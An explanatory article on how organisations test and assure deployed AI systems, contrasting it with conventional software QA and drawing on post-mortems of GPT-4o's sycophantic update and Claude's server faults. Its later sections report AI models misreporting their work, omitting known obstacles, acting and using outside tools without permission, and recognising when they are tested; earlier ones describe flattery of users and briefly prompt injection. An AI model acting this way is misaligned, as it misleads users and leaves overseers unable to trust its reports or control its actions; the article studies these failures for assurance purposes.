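# How organisations test and assure deployed AI systems, and how this differs from conventional quality assurance

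## What conventional quality assurance assumes, and where AI systems depart from it

Quality assurance (QA) is the planned work an organisation does to gain confidence that a product meets its requirements. In software, most of that work is testing, in which people run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Shops, hospitals, banks and public bodies now also run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose behaviour comes largely from a model derived from data. They need to know whether such a system behaves acceptably before they deploy it and whether it still does a year later, and they have to convince customers, regulators and insurers that it does. AI assurance is the usual name for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system for a stated use.

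Organisations usually test and assure a whole AI system in real use, including the model, its prompts (the standing instructions it receives), data, tools, interface and users. Two shops can use the same language model, and one can still give customers wrong answers because its policy document is two years old.

### Testing a refund calculator

Suppose a shop's refund program follows three rules. A customer gets the full price back for an item returned within 30 days, half the price from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after day 60. These rules come close to a specification, which a 1990 engineering glossary defines as a document that sets out what a system must do in a "complete, precise, verifiable manner" (cited in Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*).

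A tester writes test cases from the specification, each with an input and an expected result. For an £80 coat, a return on day 10 or day 30 should give a refund of £80, a return on day 31 or day 60 should give £40, and a return on day 61 should give nothing. The tester includes the days on either side of each boundary because programmers often make mistakes there. These five cases run every branch of the program, so the tester can report full coverage, where coverage is the share of the code or requirements that the tests reach.

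Suppose the day-30 case comes out at £40. The tester logs a defect, and a developer finds that the code reads "fewer than 30 days" instead of "30 days or fewer" and corrects it. The five cases then serve as regression tests. The shop reruns them after every change, such as adding a longer window for Christmas presents, to check whether something that used to work has broken.

The shop also needs exit criteria, which are rules for when to stop testing and release. Training material from ASTQB, the American body for software-testing qualifications, gives examples such as targets for the coverage of product risks, requirements or acceptance criteria. The shop might release only when every requirement has a test, every test passes and no serious defect remains open. It also records which version of each test it ran, a practice called configuration management.

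Conventional quality assurance relies on four assumptions that usually go unstated: someone can state the right answer in advance, the same input gives the same output, the program stays the same until the organisation changes it, and a failed test can be traced to a specific place in the code.

### The same job done by an AI assistant

The shop now gives its customers an AI assistant that reads their messages, looks up the policy and the order, and replies in ordinary language. A customer writes that the coat was a present, that their sister bought it in the sale about a month ago, and that the zip has broken. The three rules do not settle this case, because "about a month" may mean day 30 or day 31, consumer law may apply to the broken zip, and it is unclear whether the refund belongs to the customer or the sister.

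The shop can add rules, but customers will keep raising cases that no rule covers. Jöckel and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely describe the behaviour of a model trained on labelled examples, because the model learns that behaviour from data and no developer defines it. Requirements then become probabilistic. In their example, a road-sign reader must detect stop signs with a probability of 91%. The shop might similarly require that 98% of answers agree with its policy. It would then be accepting in advance that some answers will be wrong, without knowing which customers will get them.

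Judging the answers is harder too. A test oracle is whatever tells a tester whether an output is correct. For the calculator it was a list of five amounts. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the literature on large language models (LLMs), notes that a test is only as good as its oracle, and that for many programs there is no easy way to know the right answer beforehand. Testers call this the oracle problem. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using software tools, a range of answers can be correct, not just one. The shop's assistant may state the half refund in a line or ask for the receipt first, and both replies are fine. A third reply may read just as smoothly but promise the full price. A program that compares text cannot tell the acceptable replies from the wrong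 one, so the shop must pay people to read them or use a second language model as a judge, and either can be wrong.

Even answer keys that researchers prepare carefully can contain errors. τ-bench is a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent issues refunds, changes bookings and handles cancellations. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of its 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The same agents' measured accuracy was markedly higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set.

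Some costly mistakes happen even where a good oracle, meaning a source of correct answers to test against, exists. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The reply linked to Air Canada's policy page, which excluded claims after travel. The airline refused the refund, and Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. A tester could have caught the error by asking one question and comparing the answer with the policy page. The case is good evidence that a short, checkable policy does not protect a company that never checks answers against it, but it tells us little about language models in particular because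 Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

Outputs also vary between runs. A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally picks each one partly at random. Operators can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies differed because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the sum can change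 which one the model picks. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

That difference harms nobody, but it matters more when the close choice is between granting and refusing a refund. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, with temperature at zero wherever they could set it. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, including some from 2026, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. In the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules. The researchers tried only one agent set-up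 on each set of tasks and used a language model to grade the breaches, so another set-up could give different figures.

Because an AI system's behaviour comes from data and instructions, small edits can have wide effects. If the shop adds a sentence about Christmas presents to the prompt, replies about broken zips may change. For this reason, the Australian government's guidance *Evaluate* calls for more thorough regression testing of AI systems. It also warns that a system that keeps learning in use will change without a formal update. Customers' questions may also move away from the ones the shop tested, which is one form of what practitioners call drift.

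### A component that belongs to someone else

The shop probably rents its model from a supplier, who can change it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine such suppliers make public. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only five document a fixed version that a customer can keep using, and only two publish a central list of which version each general name points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the supplier's safety evaluation. Because the study looked only at public information, it shows that customers cannot check this, but not that suppliers often make undisclosed changes.

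Changes to a supplier's model are hard to detect from outside. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which database code from Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper treats this as a hint that the supplier had made an undisclosed change. That may be right, but a model whose outputs vary anyway can produce the same pattern without any change. Only repeated runs on both days could separate the two explanations.

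Suppliers announce the retirement of old models openly, but even then many customers react late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public code on GitHub and estimated that 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Some of those applications were probably idle, since Kim's coders classed only 40% of the late moves as repairs to a working product. Most developers made the switch by replacing one model name with another. Only 4.5% of the messages attached to the changes mention an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of the changes added any test or evaluation code.

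### Where the fault lies

The calculator's defect was in a single comparison, which a developer could find and correct on its own. Jöckel and colleagues argue that a model learned from data has no equivalent fault. Testers therefore report an overall figure such as accuracy. If the figure is too low, the team builds a new model and tests it on fresh data, because knowledge of the old test data could influence the new model.

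This is too bleak for a system like the shop's, which has many parts besides the model. When the assistant gives a wrong answer, the search may have fetched last year's policy, and someone can replace the file. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend testing the search and the writing of the reply separately, since a correct answer does not prove that the assistant had the right document. If the model misread the right document, the fault is harder to fix. The shop can reword the prompt or filter the replies, but Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that the root cause may lie among billions of parameters trained on data the shop never saw. Huo and colleagues add that an agent's early misreading may show only many steps later, so they want testers to examine the full record of steps as well as the result.

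### Metamorphic testing

In 1998, before any of these systems existed, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing as one answer to the oracle problem. It checks relations between outputs when nobody knows the correct output for a given input. The tester runs the program on an input and on a version of it changed in a controlled way, then reports a failure if the two outputs do not have the expected relation. Terragni gives the example of squaring, where a number and its negative must produce the same result.

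Many such relations apply to the refund assistant. Rewording the question or changing the customer's name should not change the refund. Doubling the price should double it, and moving the return date later should never increase it. Someone has to work out each relation once, but a computer can then apply it to any number of generated questions without anyone writing down the correct answers.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) implemented 36 metamorphic relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. By Terragni's account, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for particular relations. The team then checked 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real errors. In the rest, for example, the rewording had changed the meaning or both outputs were acceptable.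 If that sample is typical, the real error rate was nearer 11%. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old, so the figures are more informative about the method than about current products.

Metamorphic testing detects inconsistency, so it misses errors that a system makes consistently. A chatbot that gives every customer the same wrong advice about bereavement fares, however they phrase the question, passes the rewording test. To catch that error, the company still needs to check the answers against its policy page.

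### What carries over

Much of conventional quality assurance still applies to AI systems, but the criteria for passing a test change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed regression suite of core tasks and past failures, which runs again whenever the model, the prompt, the search method or the underlying documents change. Testers look for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data rather than checking that the wording is identical.

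Release criteria still apply to AI systems, but as thresholds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated runs and for minimum acceptable results that the organisation sets before testing starts. A team that sets the minimum after seeing a score of 94% can easily persuade itself that 94% is enough. The same document keeps the measures separate, so that a high success rate cannot offset forbidden actions in a combined score.

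The shop can also keep its old calculator program. If the assistant only works out what the customer is asking and passes the price and dates to that program, the five test cases are still enough to test the arithmetic. The shop must also test whether the assistant passes on the right price and dates and reports the result faithfully.

The international standards treat AI testing as a continuation of conventional software testing. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a family of software-testing standards covering concepts, processes, documentation and test design techniques. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025), a technical specification, applies that family to AI systems. Its final draft, from June 2025, treats the existing concepts and document templates as suitable for any AI system, and adds tests of data quality, tests of the model and new coverage measures. Testers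 choose among these according to risk. The shop would list what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then set its testing priorities from that list. Showing one customer another's order would rank near the top, promising refunds that nobody is owed a little lower, and a stiff tone near the bottom.

Badagi and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Thoughtworks, go further and argue that conventional QA is structurally unsuited to AI systems, which teams cannot verify as correct and can only evaluate with growing confidence. Yet much conventional software never met the assumptions of conventional QA either. Many programs have no adequate written specification. Programmers have also long put up with flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although the code has not changed, and Huo and colleagues liken the behaviour of agents to these tests. Variation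 between runs is also partly an engineering choice. In an experiment by He, changing how the servers did their arithmetic made all 1,000 replies about Feynman identical. The change also slowed the servers, and in a separate speed test a batch of work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

AI systems differ from conventional software partly in degree, and randomness is the weakest reason for calling them different in kind. An assistant that always gives the same answer to the same question can still be wrong every time, and its answer can still change when a customer rewords the question. Open-ended questions, the lack of a fault to repair and dependence on a supplier are harder to eliminate than randomness. A company can keep an old software library for as long as it likes, but it loses a rented model when the supplier switches it off. Coverage also has no settled replacement. Huo and colleagues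 report that no measure of when an agent has been tested enough is widely accepted, and that teams rely on their own judgement for each project.

### How much a clean test run proves

When single answers prove little, testers need statistics. Let p be the chance that the assistant answers a question wrongly, with questions drawn at random from a fixed source. If the runs are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the largest p that would still give a one-in-twenty chance of n correct answers in a row. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so this limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations.

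If 300 runs produce no failures, the shop can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it answers 10,000 refund questions a day, it could still be sending out nearly 100 wrong answers daily. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. To get below 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a person or a model has to judge each one. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of a requirement for 95% accuracy with 99.9% confidence, which by the same reasoning would need 135 correct answers in a row.

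The limit holds only for questions like those in the test. If the shop runs one question about a coat 300 times, it learns only how the system answers that question, and asking thirty questions ten times each does not give 300 independent trials. If the test set has no questions about presents, the shop can't use the result to judge how the system answers them.

Errors also build up over a task. Suppose the assistant must take ten steps to settle a return, such as finding the order, reading the date and checking the policy, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole task has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of success. To raise that to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing software problems often take more than 40 steps. At 95% per step, a 40-step task would succeed only about 13% of the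 time. Real steps are not independent. An agent may notice a slip and repair it, or an early misunderstanding may spoil every later step, so testers have to measure the success rate of whole tasks as well as calculating it from individual steps.

### Testing, evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

People in the field use the terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation loosely. For a shop's AI assistant, testing means running the assistant and checking what it does. An evaluation is a repeatable measurement of its behaviour on a set of tasks, usually reported as a rate or score, such as 96% correct on 500 refund questions. Verification means checking its answers against the written policy. Validation means finding out whether it serves real customers with real complaints. An assistant can pass verification but fail validation if the policy leaves out what customers most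 often ask.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. An auditor might ask for proof that the shop reran its regression suite before each release, as its own rules require, without ever asking the assistant a question. Certification goes a step further than an audit, because a separate body formally states that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate under it does not include an error rate for any assistant. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. A third party is an assessor independent of both the system's supplier and its user.

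Assurance draws on all of these to support a claim that someone outside the team can rely on. The methods are still new. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) announced a framework that combines testing, evaluation, verification and validation and focuses on AI systems' real-world effects.

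### Product quality, and security and governance

Organisations bring two questions to this work. The first, about product quality, is whether the assistant works for its users. To answer it, the team samples typical user questions, measures how often the assistant answers correctly and tries to raise that rate. Rabanser and colleagues take this approach and exclude deliberate attacks from their study.

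Security and governance concern whether someone can abuse the assistant and who is responsible for what it does. A customer may hide an instruction to approve every refund in a message or a scanned receipt, an attack called prompt injection. Averages help little here, because the 3/n rule holds only if questions arrive as they did in the test, whereas an attacker searches for a wording that works and then reuses it. Security teams therefore use red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They also limit the possible harm, for instance by requiring a member of staff to approve any refund above £100 that the assistant proposes.

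Function and security can conflict, since an assistant that refuses every unusual request is hard to cheat but of little use to a customer with a broken zip. In practice, most testing focuses on function. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests dealt with security, performance, privacy and similar requirements.

Testing cannot settle who is responsible for a mistake, so that question can fall to a tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, suggesting in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

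## Two failures that AI developers' own tests missed: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Claude in August 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, test their systems far more heavily than Air Canada appears to have tested its chatbot, but both have released changes that made their products worse. Each then published a post-mortem, an engineering report on why a failure happened and why nobody caught it sooner. Outsiders cannot check these reports against the companies' records, but the accounts include dates, shares of traffic and admissions of misjudgement that companies rarely make public.

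### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure. An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on 2 May it published a full explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

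The bug came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably added to the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

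The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers before any user tries the model. OpenAI's question sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

Experienced model designers also talked to the new version, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and were mostly concerned about a change in tone and style. Sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

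Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most dealt with malicious users seeking help to do harm, and others covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also evaluated its models for deception and hallucination (confidently inventing facts), but used those evaluations more to track progress than to block releases. None of these evaluations tested whether a model was too agreeable to ordinary users.

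OpenAI ran an A/B test last. In this kind of test, a company gives the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and leaves the others on the old one, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the version. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The small group that tried the update seemed to like it.

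OpenAI therefore had good scores and satisfied users, but a few uneasy experts. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". The scores deserved less weight than they got, because OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then measured success in the A/B test partly by the same clicks. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would do well on that measure, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI surer that people liked the model. The expert testers were the only source of evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

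### Why no test measured flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as a model mirroring its user and users relying on it emotionally, but their work had not yet become part of that process.

A conventional tester would recognise this gap, because one of the exit criteria for the refund calculator was that every requirement should have a test. A reviewer who applied that criterion to the Model Spec line by line would have found a requirement without one. The lack of a complete specification explains many failures of AI testing, but in this case the Model Spec already contained the untested requirement.

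Metamorphic testing can detect flattery even when there is no single right reply, as when a person asks about their business plan. A tester can ask the model to grade an essay, then ask again after adding that the user wrote it and is proud of it. The grade should stay the same. With a few hundred such pairs, a team can measure how often the grade changes and compare that rate from one version of the model to the next.

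Validation also failed. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that does little damage in a reply about a spreadsheet formula matters much more when someone asks whether to stop a treatment or leave a marriage.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measures or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback. Volunteers can describe what bothers them instead of only giving a thumbs-down. OpenAI promised to announce even minor updates, because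 it had thought this one too subtle to announce and had put too little detail in its release notes.

### Three server faults behind Claude

Four months later, some Claude users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces the decline to faults in the servers that run the models, not to training this time. Anthropic uses three families of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so engineers have to check any change to the servers in many configurations.

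A routing error did the most widespread damage that Anthropic could measure. From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across machines, unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. On Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

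About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If each message is routed independently and 0.8% are misrouted, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. With sticky routing, some users avoid the problem altogether while others get a long run of bad answers.

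On 25 August a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some replies by giving a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

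The remaining fault was in the code that picks each token. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that this code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the post-mortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) they deployed new code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

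The workaround had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and believed it might also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests.

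### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and engineers' spot checks, and then deploys them to a small "canary" group. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture" what users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes a line of broken code may see the error message and correct it. A benchmark that scores only the finished task then records a success, even though a user would have seen the mistake and waited longer.

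Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Later the faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. One customer might report foreign characters and another poor reasoning, while a third saw nothing wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

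Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September. It rolled back the new token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 the same day and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled the code back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the fault on that model. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists no ongoing issues in its entry for 12 September, but the routing fix was still being rolled out. The rollout was finished on Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September and was still incomplete on Bedrock when the post-mortem was published.

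Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed evaluations that distinguish working set-ups from broken ones more reliably, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Live testing matters most for the routing error, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing fault.

### How many runs it takes to see a small decline

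Anthropic also blamed itself for relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. The amount of noise is easy to underestimate. Suppose the old version of a system succeeds on 90% of tasks and the new one on 88%. A team wants no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of noticing the drop when it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of runs it needs for each version is about

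n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and together they make 2.8. The bracket measures how much individual results vary, which here is 0.09 + 0.1056. Dividing that by 0.02² and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 3,800 runs per version, or 7,600 in all.

Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs per version to detect, and a fall to 89% takes about 14,700. A team with 500 runs per version would notice the two-point drop only about one time in six. If it runs 40 separate evaluations on a model that has not changed, it should also expect two false alarms, one of them an apparent decline. People who have investigated a few false alarms learn to ignore small declines.

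A fault that affects few requests is harder still to find. Suppose, for illustration, that going to the wrong server halved a request's chance of success. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall success would fall from 90% to 89.64%, and a team would need about 110,000 runs per version to detect the drop. With 16% affected, it would need about 350. On these assumptions, the routing error was very hard to detect with a general benchmark for three weeks, then easy to detect after 29 August for anyone measuring live traffic.

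Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Testing for a specific fault reduces it much more. Thai characters should almost never appear in an English reply, so a tester who finds one has found a defect without comparing averages. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in 1% of replies. But someone has to think of the fault first, and Anthropic wrote its test for such characters after users had encountered the problem.

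### Claude Code in 2026

Despite these measures, Anthropic had to publish a similar report seven months later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users seeing very different symptoms depending on when they worked and which features they used. The models themselves were sound, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the trouble to changes in the software around them, each of which got past the company's checks in a different way.

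On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its evaluations had correctly measured slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic considered this a good trade-off, but users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. More test runs would have made no difference, because the disagreement was about how much quality to give up for faster answers.

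A change on 26 March was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave its own models the faulty code and the surrounding code to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

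On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that capped the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Engineers investigating the complaints removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If 3% means three percentage points from a base of 90%, detecting it takes about 1,800 runs per version, so a smaller test could easily have missed it even if it used the right tasks.

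Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints were "grounded in real problems". In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with users. Its new measures include having more staff use the same build as the public, running a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the prompt changes, and gradually releasing any change that might reduce quality.

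### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests did stop a model's release. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company dropped the release over concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Journal report, Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), described the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

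Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision to shelve it did not cover every model numbered 6.1, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for a sibling, GPT-6.1 Terra.

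The difference from April 2025 is largely in the release criteria. At that time OpenAI measured deception mainly to follow progress, and a bad result would not normally have delayed a launch. After the GPT-4o affair it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and in 2026 a rise in deception helped to block one. That decision is consistent with OpenAI keeping its promise, but also with it responding to pressure, since Zeff places the decision after a summer of reports about AI systems "going rogue". Dishonesty about completed work is also easier to test for than flattery, because a program can compare what an agent reports with the log of what it did, which gives the tester an oracle.

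OpenAI can also run such tests on a large scale. It tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. With that many runs per version, a team can detect a fall from 90% to about 89.5%.

Outsiders cannot tell whether shelving GPT-6.1 Astra prevented any harm, because the public never used it. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* described the decision as a delay, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI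 had shelved the previous candidate. To judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September, an outsider would need the threshold and both models' scores, but the summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the withheld model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

Outside testers did find one fault before release. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a variant that, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault lay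 in a second layer of protection that a test of the finished product would not have checked.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product goes on sale. The GPT-4o launch supports that objection in one respect, because there too OpenAI's own experts had warned it and it was free to overrule them.

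### What staged rollout and rollback can do

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, watches the results, and widens the release in steps. A soak period is the minimum wait between steps. Problems caught early affect fewer people. A busy service also gathers 3,800 runs per version within minutes, but it doesn't know whether each one went well. If users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one reply in 200, a team needs 760,000 replies per version to collect 3,800 ratings, and the GPT-4o trial showed that ratings can be badly misleading.

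Canary releases can also miss errors that take time to grow. Anthropic was already using canary groups in August 2025, but the routing error stayed small for 24 days until an unrelated change to load balancing enlarged it. A one-week soak period after 5 August would have ended with the error at 0.8%. Companies therefore need to keep measuring after a rollout is complete, and to treat server maintenance as a release. Changes also combined harmfully in the other failures. Each part of the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone, and the length limit in Claude Code caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

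When these safeguards fail, a developer can still roll back, or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI quickly did with GPT-4o. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI had only one recent update to suspect and still had the previous version ready. Anthropic had made several changes within a few days and could not tell which change caused which complaints, so the routing error went unfixed for a month.

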